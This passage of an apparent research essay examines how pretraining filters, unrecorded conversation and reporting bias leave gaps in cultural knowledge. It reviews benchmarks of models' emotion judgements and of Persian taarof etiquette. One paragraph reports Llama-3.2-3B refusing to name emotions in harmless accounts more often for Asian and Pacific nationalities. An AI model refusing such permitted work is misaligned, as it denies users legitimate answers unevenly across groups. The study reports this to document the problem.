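Quality filters raise a similar problem. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) scores each page in its Somali corpus by how many of the page's five-character sequences also appear in Wikipedia text. This method takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but it gives lower scores to news reports that contain many Somali names. It would probably also give lower scores to conversation, because half-sentences, slang and repeated words are unlike encyclopaedia text. Apertus ranks documents by quality in its 20 best-covered languages, including Arabic and Persian, and keeps only the top 10% or 33%. A language with a large share of the original corpus may therefore have a smaller share of the training text.

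There is more research on filters against offensive content. When Google built the C4 corpus in 2019, it removed any page containing a word on a blocklist, whatever the context. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the removed pages and found that the blocklist had disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. It also removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language, the variety of English associated with many Black Americans. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that this variety is often under-represented and misrepresented in more recent open corpora. Even a country whose people write a great deal online, such as the United States, can have groups whose speech is rare in pretraining data.

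Newer filters use trained classifiers as well as word lists. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two classifiers and two word lists, one of them a list of sexual terms, on English sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among the sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the list of sexual terms flagged 61% of those that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that filters against harmful content always removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

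Some figures in the 2026 audit are hard to interpret. The list of sexual terms flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. That looks more like a quirk of the list, or of a few odd pages, than a general bias against Central America. Two linguistics students read 500 of the audit's sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. But the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the filters may be wrong less often on ordinary text.

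One of the flagged sentences described how someone scrapes rough skin off a wart to examine it. Such errors are worrying in medicine and therapy, where people talk frankly about bodies, sex, drugs and abuse. A word list that removes pornography can easily also remove a rape survivor's account of her first counselling session. The audit did not measure how much text of this kind the filters remove. It also did not measure customs, because its categories were groups of people, and a filter that removes mentions of a group doesn't necessarily remove evidence of its customs. *AboutMe* (2024) comes a little closer. It used websites' self-descriptions to trace the effects of English-language filters, and compared sites by topic, such as church, law, health care or personal blogging.

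### Talk that nobody writes down

All these figures describe text on the web, but most conversation is never put there. Families don't publish what they say at dinner, and therapists and doctors have a duty to keep what they hear confidential. Schools seldom record lessons, and the children's privacy is a good reason not to share any recordings they do make.

Persian has a lot of digital text, but some kinds of conversation may still be scarce in it. Mortazavi and colleagues list a web corpus of 72.9 billion tokens and another corpus of nearly 20 million blog posts, and argue that it is unfair to describe Persian as lacking digital text. They also note that private dialogue, clinical notes and regional usage may remain sparse in such corpora. A model could therefore be trained on billions of words of Persian that include few real examples of a host and guest practising taarof, the Iranian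 etiquette of polite offers and refusals.

Substitutes for real conversation exist, but each differs from it. One Persian corpus contains 554,621 lines of film subtitles paired with English. Scriptwriters invent film dialogue to move a plot along, and if the film is American, the Persian subtitles still reflect American manners. Another corpus has six million pairs of colloquial and formal sentences, which can teach a model how casual Persian looks but not when an Iranian would use it with her boss. Forum posts are spontaneous, but they are mostly public arguments between strangers. Patients also post about medical visits, but they have more reason to write about a rude doctor than a routine appointment.

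Researchers record conversations with the speakers' consent, but on a far smaller scale. CANDOR, the dataset used in LLM-GELI, contains roughly 850 hours of conversation, all between American strangers.

A written transcript also loses much of what the speakers used to understand each other. In 2009 the linguist Tanya Stivers and her colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. Speakers of all ten tended to avoid long gaps and talking over each other, but the average gap ranged from almost nothing in Japanese to nearly half a second in Danish. People tended to take longer when their answer went against what the question suggested. A half-second pause before "yes" may therefore be normal in Danish but sound reluctant in Japanese, and a transcript usually leaves out the pause.

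Text also omits tone and gaze. The woman who says "Fine, no problem" when her friend cancels dinner again may sound cheerful or icy, and her friend will usually hear the difference. Text records that difference only when a writer describes it, as novelists do with phrases such as "she said coldly". Novelists also choose which silences to mention. More transcripts would help a model learn which words people choose, but not what a half-second delay means, unless the transcripts marked the delays.

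### Customs too ordinary to mention

People leave things out even when they do write. A cook who explains how to make soup doesn't add that guests will eat it with spoons. In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme called this problem reporting bias, meaning that how often text mentions something is a poor guide to how often it happens. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats two of their examples. Writers rarely say that grass is green, because readers already know it. News reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

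Manners also go mostly unrecorded, because people write about breaches and surprises more than the customs themselves. In a home where hosts always offer food twice, a host is unlikely to write in her diary, "I offered again, because her first refusal was only polite." She is more likely to mention the cousin who took a guest's first "no" literally and cleared the table. This happens even in languages with plenty of web pages. Germans, for example, may write little online about how long a German visitor should stay after coffee, since German readers have little need to be told.

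Outsiders have more reason than members of a culture to spell out its customs. In travel guides, business handbooks and exchange students' blogs, they explain that in a certain country you must refuse an offer twice before accepting. Such explicit rules are useful to a model, but outsiders write about what seemed strange to them, often after a short stay, and may mistake one host family's habits for a national custom. Members of the culture know when the rule doesn't apply, for example between sisters or with a guest who is obviously in a hurry, but they usually show these exceptions in stories and messages without explaining them. A model that has read mostly outsiders' accounts might therefore state the rule correctly but apply it to the wrong people.

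Page counts can't separate text written by people within a culture from text written about it for outsiders. In their audit, Al Ghussin and colleagues assign a document to Egypt if its web address points there, so a tour operator's guide for British visitors may count as Egyptian. They warn that their region labels do not identify an author's location or culture, and that their categories miss tacit knowledge and the norms of interaction.

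How much reporting bias harms a model is an open question. The evidence comes mainly from experiments on colour, where answers are easy to mark because most people agree on the typical colours of common objects. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), language models made larger errors on objects whose colours the text misrepresented more. Training on images as well as text reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested much larger models, including GPT-3, on the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias from text alone. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) similarly summarises earlier work on world knowledge as showing that models partly overcome the bias but still reflect it.

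This is fairly encouraging for manners, because a large model may likewise be able to infer a custom from thousands of scenes in which nobody explains it. But text from around the world is less consistent about customs than about the colour of bananas, because a second offer is polite in one family and pushy in another. Photographs also help less with customs than with colour, since a picture of a guest shaking her head doesn't show whether she means it.

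People face the same difficulty when they learn from talk alone. *Event knowledge in large language models* mentions research on blind people, whose beliefs about the usual colours of animals match the incomplete information in what sighted people say. Blind people reason well about what they hear, but sighted people tend not to mention an animal's colour when everyone can see it. A language model is in a similar position with dinner-table customs, and a better learning method can't fully make up for information that nobody supplied.

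### What the laboratories may have added

FineWeb and similar corpora show what is easily available on the open web. The leading laboratories may use much more, including books, licensed archives and transcripts of audio and video. They don't publish their corpora, so outsiders can't check how much African fiction or classroom talk, for example, they have added. They also seldom reveal how they filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* found that developers mostly keep the code of their harm filters closed. A gap in FineWeb therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, a gap in o3-mini's training data.

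Licensing may fill some gaps, particularly where publishers have begun to block crawlers, because a company can pay for access to the missing articles. Li and colleagues found that the number of pages from editorially independent state broadcasters in English crawls fell several-fold from late 2024, while the number from state-controlled outlets changed far less. Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% by mid-2025, though state media as a whole made up only about 0.2% of English pages. But even a complete newspaper archive contains mostly published prose and little private conversation.

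Openly licensed text has its own bias. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a search of seven Common Crawl crawls, made for a Dutch model, for pages that state a permissive licence. The search kept eight languages, all of European origin, and found 92.6 million documents in English alone. People who attach a formal licence to a web page are usually publishing something for others to reuse, so a family's group chat would hardly ever qualify.

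A developer could ask a model to generate 100,000 Amharic family dinner conversations, but this synthetic data would contain the manners that the model already associates with such dinners. If those are American manners with Ethiopian dishes, a model trained on the conversations would learn the same mistake. Synthetic dialogue can add real information if Ethiopians describe the customs for the prompt and correct the output, but the new knowledge then comes from them, and the amount is limited by their time.

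Chatbot records may be a richer source. Users writing in many languages describe quarrels with their partners and ask how to word a condolence message. A company that trains on these chats, where users permit it, has access to private matters that a web crawler would not find. But the chats contain one person's account of a quarrel, written to a machine, and rarely include what the partner said or how long any silence lasted.

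## Do models misread emotions in some cultures?

Emotion is a convenient area to check for errors that gaps in pretraining text might cause, because people can report how they would feel in a given situation. But psychologists disagree about how much emotions differ between cultures, and that affects which answers count as wrong.

### What counts as a misreading

Basic-emotion theory holds that all humans share a small set of evolved emotions, such as anger, fear and sadness, each with its own typical facial expression. Paul Ekman, the psychologist most closely associated with the theory, gathered some of his best-known evidence in Papua New Guinea around 1970. He and his colleagues read short stories to Fore people who had had little contact with outsiders, then asked them to choose the photograph of a face that fitted each story. The Fore mostly chose the faces that Ekman expected, though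 they often confused fear with surprise. The theory also allows for cultural differences, because people learn when to hide a feeling, and the same event can mean different things in different places.

Constructionists, including the psychologists James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett, argue that people share something simpler, namely feelings that are pleasant or unpleasant and calm or agitated. On their account, people turn these feelings into anger or shame by using concepts from their language and culture. They object that experiments like Ekman's gave participants a short list of options, which pushes answers towards agreement. In a 2014 study by Barrett and her colleagues, Himba people in Namibia sorted photographs of faces freely, and their piles did not match Ekman's categories well. (The Himba often described what a face was doing, such as laughing, so a defender of basic emotions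 could reply that they were sorting by something else.)

Both sides could accept that white lanterns suggest a funeral to a Chinese guest and a party to an American one, and so the guests feel differently. Their disagreement matters more for translating the names of emotions. If Ekman is right, a researcher can translate "sadness" into another language and still ask about the same emotion. But the translated word may cover a different range of feelings if Barrett is right, and a model may then score lower only because the two words differ in meaning.

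*CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work reporting that Tahitian has no direct word for sadness and Amharic has no exact term for surprise. Some of the studies it reviews found that emotion labels mostly still apply after text is translated from English into languages such as Finnish and Hindi, but another found that about half of its machine translations into Chinese lost the original emotion.

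For practical reasons, researchers who test language models usually ask a few native speakers how they would feel, treat the majority answer as correct, and count any other answer as a mistake.

### An early test in four languages

In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) asked whether multilingual models also reflect how speakers of those languages express emotion. They began with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text. Phrases that a model treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together.

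The researchers machine-translated 271 English emotion words into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and put the words in all four languages into phrases such as "I feel joy". They then measured how far each emotion lay from all the others. For each emotion, the correlation between two sets of these distances shows how similarly two models, or two languages within one model, place it relative to the others.

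When each language had its own model, the English pattern of emotion words correlated at only 0.22 with the Spanish pattern, 0.21 with the Chinese and 0.06 with the Japanese. In XLM-RoBERTa, a single model trained on many languages, the same correlations were 0.63, 0.44 and 0.49. XLM-RoBERTa's English pattern correlated at 0.76 with that of the English-only model, but its patterns for the other three languages correlated at only 0.32 to 0.38 with those of their own single-language models. Havaldar and colleagues concluded that training on many languages at once had pulled the other languages' emotion words towards English.

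That is a reasonable reading, but the experiment can't show that the pull made the model worse, because nobody measured how similar the Spanish and English patterns should be. If basic-emotion theory is right, a good model should arrange the two languages' emotions in much the same way. The single-language models were also trained on different text, so some of the differences between them may have nothing to do with culture. The word list was originally in English, and translating its 271 words into Chinese left only 210 distinct words.

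Americans tend to express pride openly, while Japanese people tend to restrain it and regard shame more favourably. To test whether GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, reflected this well-studied difference, Havaldar and colleagues gave it sentences such as "I received an award in front of my coworkers" in English and Japanese. They then measured the probability it assigned to "I feel proud" or "I feel ashamed" as the next sentence. Across six scenarios, pride was not consistently more probable in English, nor shame in Japanese. This is weak evidence, because a sentence's total probability falls as its number of tokens rises, and an English sentence and its Japanese translation may have different numbers of tokens.

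In the most direct test, researchers put 19 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They indicated Japanese culture, for example, either by writing "You live in Japan" in English or by asking the question in Japanese. Eight volunteers, two for each language, rated how closely each answer resembled what a native speaker would say. Answers in English got the highest ratings. For China and Japan, the models did worse when the language of the question was the only clue to the culture.

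In one example, GPT-4 had to say how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home. When told in English that it lived in Japan, it said it would be nervous but determined to resolve the problem. When asked in Japanese, it said the confrontation would be fun and exciting, and a good way to deepen a friendship. The raters judged the Japanese answer culturally inappropriate, but the translation may be at fault. The Japanese question uses the word *taiketsu*, which can also mean a contest, such as a video game match, and enthusiasm would be a sensible response to that.

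### The same questions in six countries

Nineteen questions are too few to compare countries, so Belay and colleagues wrote 400 for a test called CuLEmo. Each question asks how someone would feel in a situation, such as arriving at a meeting or eating with guests, without naming an emotion. They translated the questions from English, and native speakers checked the translations. At least five people from each country then labelled the questions, choosing from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral. If there was no majority, two more people voted.

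No two countries' majority answers matched on more than 55% of questions, and those for Germany and India matched on only 29%. One question was how you would feel if you had not tipped a waiter. The majority chose "guilt" in the United States, Ethiopia, India and Mexico, but "neutral" in Germany and the United Arab Emirates. GPT-4 answered "guilt" for all six countries, even though the prompt named the country each time.

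The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt named the country. The last column shows the highest score any of the 11 models reached in either language.

| Country | GPT-4, English prompt | GPT-4, local language | Gemini 1.5 Flash, English prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash, local language | Best of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | – | 56 | – | 65 |
| Mexico | 64 | 65 | 62 | 64 | 65 |
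| United Arab Emirates | 55 | 48 | 56 | 56 | 61 |
| Germany | 51 | 50 | 46 | 48 | 72 |
| Ethiopia | 54 | 29 | 51 | 51 | 54 |
| India | 40 | 40 | 41 | 41 | 41 |

These scores need careful interpretation because "neutral" was the correct answer to 87% of the German questions, 58% of the Emirati ones and about half of the American ones. A program that always answered "neutral" would have beaten every model on the German questions, and GPT-4 on the Emirati ones. Ministral-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, got the top German score of 72%, but a model can score well there just by choosing "neutral" often.

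Some of the German answers are also hard to believe. Most German raters said they would feel "neutral" on learning that they had got into medical school, while the majority in every other country chose "joy". GPT-4 answered "joy" for Germany and was marked wrong. Perhaps the German raters used "neutral" for any mild feeling, or perhaps some of them rushed. In either case, Germany's score probably reflects how raters used that label more than what Germans feel.

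The low score for India is more informative, because no model exceeded 41% in either language. Belay and colleagues also ran an easier version of the test, where models chose only between positive, negative and neutral. On this version, GPT-4's score on the Hindi questions rose from 40% to 62%. Joy was the only positive option in the original test, so much of this improvement must come from questions where GPT-4 had confused one negative emotion with another.

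Such confusions may do limited harm when a model splits a session score between turns. A model that mistakes guilt for anger can still give the turn a negative reward, though it may not identify what went wrong. But even on the easier test, GPT-4 got more than a third of the Hindi questions wrong.

### Why English prompts often did better

In CuLEmo, models usually answered more like people from a given country when the question was in English than when it was in the local language. With the country named in both versions, the English prompt scored higher in 35 of 55 combinations of model and country, the local-language prompt scored higher in 13, and seven were ties. English scored higher than Amharic for nine of the 11 models on Ethiopia, but Spanish scored higher than English for seven of the 11 on Mexico.

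Belay and colleagues recommend using English and naming the country. Those are two separate changes, and their results for GPT-4 on Ethiopia allow a comparison:

| GPT-4 on the Ethiopian questions | Country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic prompt | 27% | 29% |
| English prompt | 48% | 54% |

Switching the prompt from Amharic to English raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21 to 25 points, while naming Ethiopia raised it by only 2 to 6. GPT-4 also got 48% right from an English prompt that did not mention Ethiopia. It needed little knowledge of Ethiopian life for those answers, because people elsewhere would presumably give many of them too. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 understood the questions and instructions better in English. These results don't settle whether it also knew things about Ethiopia that it failed to use in Amharic.

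Naming the country does not reliably fix the problem on its own. In English, it raised the scores of GPT-4 and Gemini by a few points for most countries. But the scores of Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model from Meta, fell from 41% to 20% for the Emirates and from 46% to 28% for Mexico. The paper's text also gives a 21-point gain for GPT-4 in Hindi from naming India, but its results show 41% without the country and 40% with it.

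### Scenes that divide cultures

CuLEmo includes many situations in which most people would react alike. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test, CEDAR, entirely from situations that people from different cultures react to differently. It covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili, and offers 14 emotions to choose from. Each language has 1,166 written scenes and 400 with a picture, for a total of 10,962 items.

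The researchers used GPT-4.5 to turn existing collections of customs and moral situations into about 42,000 short stories, each with a question about how someone feels. Another model removed phrases that gave the emotion away. Three models then answered every question in all seven languages. The researchers discarded a story if the models gave the same emotion in every language, or if all three disagreed within a language. They kept the most divisive of the remaining stories, and at least five native speakers per language chose the correct answers.

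In one scene, relatives meet after months apart and the women greet each other with kisses on the cheek. Asked how "you" feel when exchanging the kisses, Arabic, Hindi, Spanish and Swahili speakers chose happiness, English speakers chose contentment, and Chinese and Japanese speakers chose embarrassment. A model that answers "happiness" in English is slightly wrong. The same answer in Japanese is a more serious error because it misses the embarrassment.

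The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the written scenes for five of the 17 models. The last row gives the score from always choosing each language's most common emotion.

| Model | English | Arabic | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 54 | 47 | 45 | 47 | 50 | 40 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 58 | 51 | 53 | 51 | 46 | 43 | 36 |
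| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 62 | 50 | 34 | 44 | 38 | 48 | 30 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 57 | 44 | 50 | 46 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (Alibaba) | 55 | 48 | 53 | 49 | 38 | 43 | 37 |
| Most common emotion every time | 23 | 22 | 22 | 17 | 18 | 21 | 28 |

Fifteen of the 17 models did best in English. Claude scored 30% in Japanese, barely more than it would have scored by answering "embarrassment" every time. But the ranking of the other languages doesn't match how much text each has on the web. Japanese and Chinese are among the best-covered languages in open corpora and Swahili is not, yet GPT-4o scored higher in Swahili than in either. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 also did much better in English, even though their developers are Chinese companies that presumably had plenty of Chinese text. Stronger models have since replaced several of these, so the exact figures may be out of date.

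Dai and colleagues deliberately removed the easy scenes, so the low scores also don't mean that models misread emotions in half of everyday situations. Their filter may have removed some of the most troubling scenes too. It relied on the three models to identify cultural differences, so it discarded any scene where all three wrongly judged that everyone in the world would react the same way.

Native speakers disagreed among themselves too. About four-fifths of the written items had a valid minority answer, so Dai and colleagues retested four models and accepted the two emotions that speakers chose most often. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives rare emotions as much weight as common ones. Claude scored 0.63 in English and 0.58 in Japanese, a far smaller gap than the 32 points in the table. Many of its Japanese answers that had been marked wrong were apparently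 the second most popular choice. GPT-4o still had a gap, scoring 0.76 in English and 0.59 in Japanese. The F1 scores aren't directly comparable with the figures in the table, but the results suggest that accepting only one answer exaggerates some of the differences between languages.

Vocabulary may explain part of the Japanese result. Japanese speakers chose embarrassment for 326 of the written scenes, compared with 166 for English speakers. The Japanese prompts translate "embarrassment" as *hazukashisa*, which also covers shyness and shame. If the Japanese raters saw the same word, they had a broader category than the English raters did. A constructionist would expect this mismatch. A model that took the Japanese word to mean exactly what the English one does could not answer correctly, however much it knew about Japanese families.

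The models also overused some emotions and underused others. Across all languages, Claude chose anger for the written scenes 2.8 times as often as native speakers did. GPT-4o chose anger about as often as native speakers, but happiness nearly twice as often. Both chose embarrassment too rarely, and most models chose quiet feelings too rarely and agitated ones too often. Emotion labels from either model would reflect that model's bias.

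### Writing in Japanese and feeling like a Japanese person

In their main experiment, Dai and colleagues wrote the scene and the instruction in the same language. They then tested two smaller models with mixed languages, such as a Japanese scene with an English instruction and an English list of emotions. If Japanese instructions led a model to take a Japanese point of view, they should have worked best for Japanese scenes.

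Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, scored lowest on both sets of scenes when the instructions were in Japanese. On the written Japanese scenes, it scored 36% with Japanese instructions, 43% with English and 46% with Arabic. On the scenes with pictures, it scored 30% with Japanese instructions, 44% with English and 39% with Arabic. The researchers conclude that a model can answer in a language without sharing its speakers' emotional responses. They suggest that matching the languages may bring out stereotypes, or that models reason through English internally.

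The rest of their results suggest that Gemma simply handles Japanese instructions, or the Japanese names of emotions, less well, whatever the language of the scene. Compared with English instructions, Japanese ones lowered its score on the written scenes in all seven languages, by 6 to 10 points. The 7-point loss on Japanese scenes was typical. This still supports the main conclusion, because a model that took on a Japanese viewpoint should have lost less on Japanese scenes, and Gemma showed no clear advantage there.

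Chinese instructions did show a hint of such an advantage. They lowered Gemma's score by only 5 points on the written Chinese scenes and 4 on the Japanese ones, but by 10 to 15 points on scenes in the other five languages. Perhaps they shifted its answers towards reactions that are more common in East Asia. But Chinese instructions showed no similar benefit on the scenes with pictures, and all these results come from one model.

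A model's fluency in a language is poor evidence that it can judge how speakers of that language feel. For example, a model judge may explain in flawless Japanese why a guest was delighted by a kiss on the cheek, when most Japanese raters say they would have been embarrassed.

### What models do with a nationality

If the language of a prompt doesn't convey the culture, a developer can state the nationality. Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Anger to Joy*. They used English prompts to tell four fairly small models to answer as a person from one of 110 countries, and asked which emotion that person would mainly feel in each of 7,665 situations.

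The models' answers changed with the person's nationality, often in familiar patterns. They attributed shame more often to people from Asia and the Pacific, fear and joy more often to Africans, and embarrassment more often to people from Western Europe and countries the United Nations groups with it. For "a big fight with my parents", Google's Gemma 2 attributed anger to an American and sadness to a Zambian.

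The models' explanations can be cruder than their answers. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B the case of a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house. For a Chinese person, it chose shame and its explanation referred to Confucian values of family unity. For an Indian, it chose frustration, with the explanation that heated discussions would be common in India because of cultural and family expectations. For an American, it chose anxiety about where the argument might lead. Some Chinese couples may well feel ashamed of quarrelling about a house, but others surely feel only annoyance.

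The situations came from ISEAR, an international survey in which students described occasions when they had felt a particular emotion. The dataset records who wrote each account, so Kamruzzaman and colleagues could compare the models with real people from 16 countries. For this comparison, they limited the models to the survey's seven emotions. The survey's emotion labels are unusually good reference answers because each comes from the person who felt the emotion, not from someone imagining it.

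Averaged over the four models, accuracy was high everywhere for joy (85% to 98%) and sadness (75% to 95%). It varied far more for other emotions:

| Country | Anger | Disgust | Shame | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 65 | 41 | 20 | 79 |
| Sweden | 33 | 49 | 21 | 62 |
| Spain | 41 | 70 | 42 | 60 |
| India | 55 | 47 | 50 | 61 |
| China | 36 | 41 | 34 | 47 |
| Zambia | 56 | 31 | 39 | 62 |
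| Malawi | 66 | 53 | 65 | 78 |

The scores do not divide simply between Western countries and the rest. Malawi has the highest scores for anger and shame, and the highest average across all seven emotions, at 74%. China has the lowest average, at 55%, followed by Sweden at 58%. Countries average only about 70 accounts per emotion, so a 10-point gap for one emotion could easily be chance, but the differences in the averages are too large for that.

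Malawi's result doesn't fit well with the idea that accuracy increases with the amount of text. FineWeb-2 contains only a few hundred documents in Chichewa from Malawi, although English pages also describe the country. The students who took part in the international survey may have had more in common with one another than with most people in their own countries. The test was entirely in English, so it does not show how well the models would understand a conversation in Chichewa.

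When the person's gender was added, the models also applied gender stereotypes, attributing anger more often to men and sadness and fear more often to women. This slightly raised their accuracy for anger in most of the male groups, and for sadness and fear in the female ones, but lowered it for joy in almost every group. A stereotype can therefore improve a model's average score while making it worse at recognising the emotions of people who don't fit the stereotype.

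Models may also refuse to answer. Llama-3.2-3B refused about 6% of the time for nationalities from Asia and the Pacific, and under 4% for other regions. For a North Korean, it refused to name the emotion even in an account of joy at a father coming home after a long illness. If a developer leaves such refusals out of the training data, some groups will end up with fewer labels than others.

### Whose feelings set the standard

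A high score means only that a model agrees with the people who supplied the answers. Belay and colleagues recruited people from each country, mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Few of its workers live outside the United States and India, so the pool of Germans or Emiratis must have been fairly small. Dai and colleagues used Prolific to recruit native speakers of each language, which is a looser requirement than coming from a particular country. A Spanish speaker might come from Madrid or Lima, and a Swahili speaker might have lived in London for twenty years.

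People who do paid tasks online also tend to be younger and more used to the internet than others in their country. This could make models look better at reading emotions than they are, because the raters resemble the people who wrote much of the web. An elderly farmer in rural Ethiopia might disagree with both the model and the raters.

Most of these raters also imagined themselves in a situation described to them. Judging a conversation is a different task, because the model has to infer from a reply like "Fine, no problem" whether a particular woman is hurt. A model could know that most Mexicans would be angry about a cancelled dinner and still miss the anger in a polite reply. It could also pick up the tone of the reply without knowing how most Mexicans would react.

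## Do models mistake general politeness for correct manners?

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say, "Be my guest this time." A foreign passenger might thank him politely and leave without paying. An Iranian would usually recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying, as the driver expects.

The driver's offer is an example of taarof, the Persian etiquette of ritual offers and refusals. Someone practising it may decline a gift at first, play down a compliment or hold back from asking a favour. But taarof is not always welcome. If an employee offers the chief executive a traditional tea at a meeting, a refusal could seem disrespectful. A model therefore has to get both the ritual and the occasion right, and polite wording doesn't show whether it has.

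### A test built on taarof

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduced TaarofBench, a set of 450 short role-plays that test models on taarof. Each describes a place, two roles and some background, and gives the other person's words. The model then writes the next line. About 70% of the scenes call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place.

The researchers collected 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural sources. They wrote scenes based on these, each with a short statement of the expected reply. For example, a person offered tea should decline at first. GPT-4 then produced two variations of each scene, and five native Persian speakers reviewed the whole set.

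The expected replies therefore come mostly from written descriptions of taarof, and some are debatable. In one scene, a boss suggests sushi for a team dinner to an employee who is allergic to seafood, and the employee is supposed to keep quiet about the allergy at first. A model that promised to find a sushi restaurant without seafood got no credit, though some Iranians might well find that reply acceptable.

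GPT-4 also marked the replies. It was given the scene, the reply and the expected behaviour, and answered yes or no to whether the reply matched that behaviour. It agreed with the researchers on 94% of the 50 replies they labelled by hand. This is good evidence for the marking, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 understands taarof, because the prompt stated the expected behaviour, whereas o3-mini is given no such rule in LLM-GELI.

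Sadr and colleagues tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 further trained on Persian. The prompts were in English and stated that the scene was set in Iran. For comparison, 33 people responded to 30 of the scenes. They included heritage speakers, who typically learn a language from family while growing up in another country. The table shows the percentage of replies that met the expectation.

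| Who answered | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 |

Both the models and the non-Iranians did well when a direct reply was correct, so high scores in the last column don't require much knowledge of Iran. When the scene called for taarof, no model exceeded 42%. Llama 3 did best, slightly ahead of Dorna.

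Each human group had only 11 people, so if one non-Iranian had got every scene right instead of fewer than half, the group's average would have risen by about five points. The 40-point gap between native speakers and non-Iranians is too large to explain this way, but the close match between non-Iranians and the best model could be a coincidence.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that a test of one politeness ritual is too narrow to measure a model's alignment with a culture. The objection is fair, since a low score on TaarofBench doesn't show that a model knows little about Iran in general. But the narrow focus is useful for comparing politeness with correct manners, because the benchmark's scenes specify what a correct reply should do.

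### What a politeness score would teach

Sadr and colleagues also ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, a classifier from Intel that sorts text into four levels of politeness. It rated 84.5% of the replies "polite" or "somewhat polite". Only 41.7% of the same replies met the expectation in scenes that called for taarof. For example, a colleague offers some of his lunch, and Llama 3 replies, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." Polite Guard rated this polite, but Persian manners call for refusing at first.

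Even if Polite Guard rated every correct reply as polite, the two percentages mean that another 42.8% of replies were rated polite but broke the custom. At least half of the replies it approved were therefore wrong.

Now suppose a developer used such a classifier as a reward model. Many training algorithms measure a reply's reward against the average for the same prompt, so only above-average replies become more probable. Imagine that a chatbot playing the taxi passenger gives each of these three replies a third of the time:

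| Reply to the driver (invented) | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| "How kind of you! Have a lovely evening." | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| "No, please, I must pay you." | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| "OK. Bye." | 0.30 | −0.40 |

At first, training makes both polite replies more common and the curt one rarer, which would be an improvement in most countries. Once the curt reply has disappeared, the average score lies between 0.85 and 0.95. The offer to pay is now below average, so further training makes it rarer too. The chatbot learns to accept the free ride politely instead of offering to pay.

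The result depends on a small difference between two high scores. If the classifier scored the offer to pay higher, the chatbot would learn the custom by luck. If it scored both replies equally, training would not push the chatbot away from its initial habit, which for Llama 3 was usually to skip the ritual. Sadr and colleagues report how many replies passed, but not whether Polite Guard scored correct replies higher than incorrect ones. A test called CRISP checks more directly how reward models score polite but wrong answers.

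The developer could instead reward refusals, but the chatbot would then turn down the employee's tea. The listener's reaction might not help much either. A driver who has made a ritual offer can't easily complain when the passenger accepts it, so he may just say goodnight. In a transcript, the exchange would look pleasant and polite.

A judge that applies the right rule can still reward bad reasoning. Sadr and colleagues wrote 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in a speaker's gender. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6% of scenes when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when that person was a man. In one scene, it insisted on paying for a woman's dinner on the grounds that custom required the man to pay, although the prompt had not said its character was a man. A judge that checks only whether the reply insists on paying would mark this as correct, and a chatbot trained on the judge's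 scores could learn the stereotype along with the custom.

### Persian prompts and a few hundred examples

All five models did better when the researchers translated the scenes into Persian. On scenes that called for taarof, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. On the CuLEmo emotion test, by contrast, models mostly did better with English prompts.

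The difference may come from the tasks. CuLEmo requires only an emotion label, whereas a Persian offer in a role-play may readily prompt a model to produce the phrases that usually follow it. The larger models evidently had some knowledge of taarof that they didn't use in English, which matters for whether scarce data caused their errors. But these gains were measured only in scenes that called for taarof, so a model could have achieved them partly by refusing everything more often.

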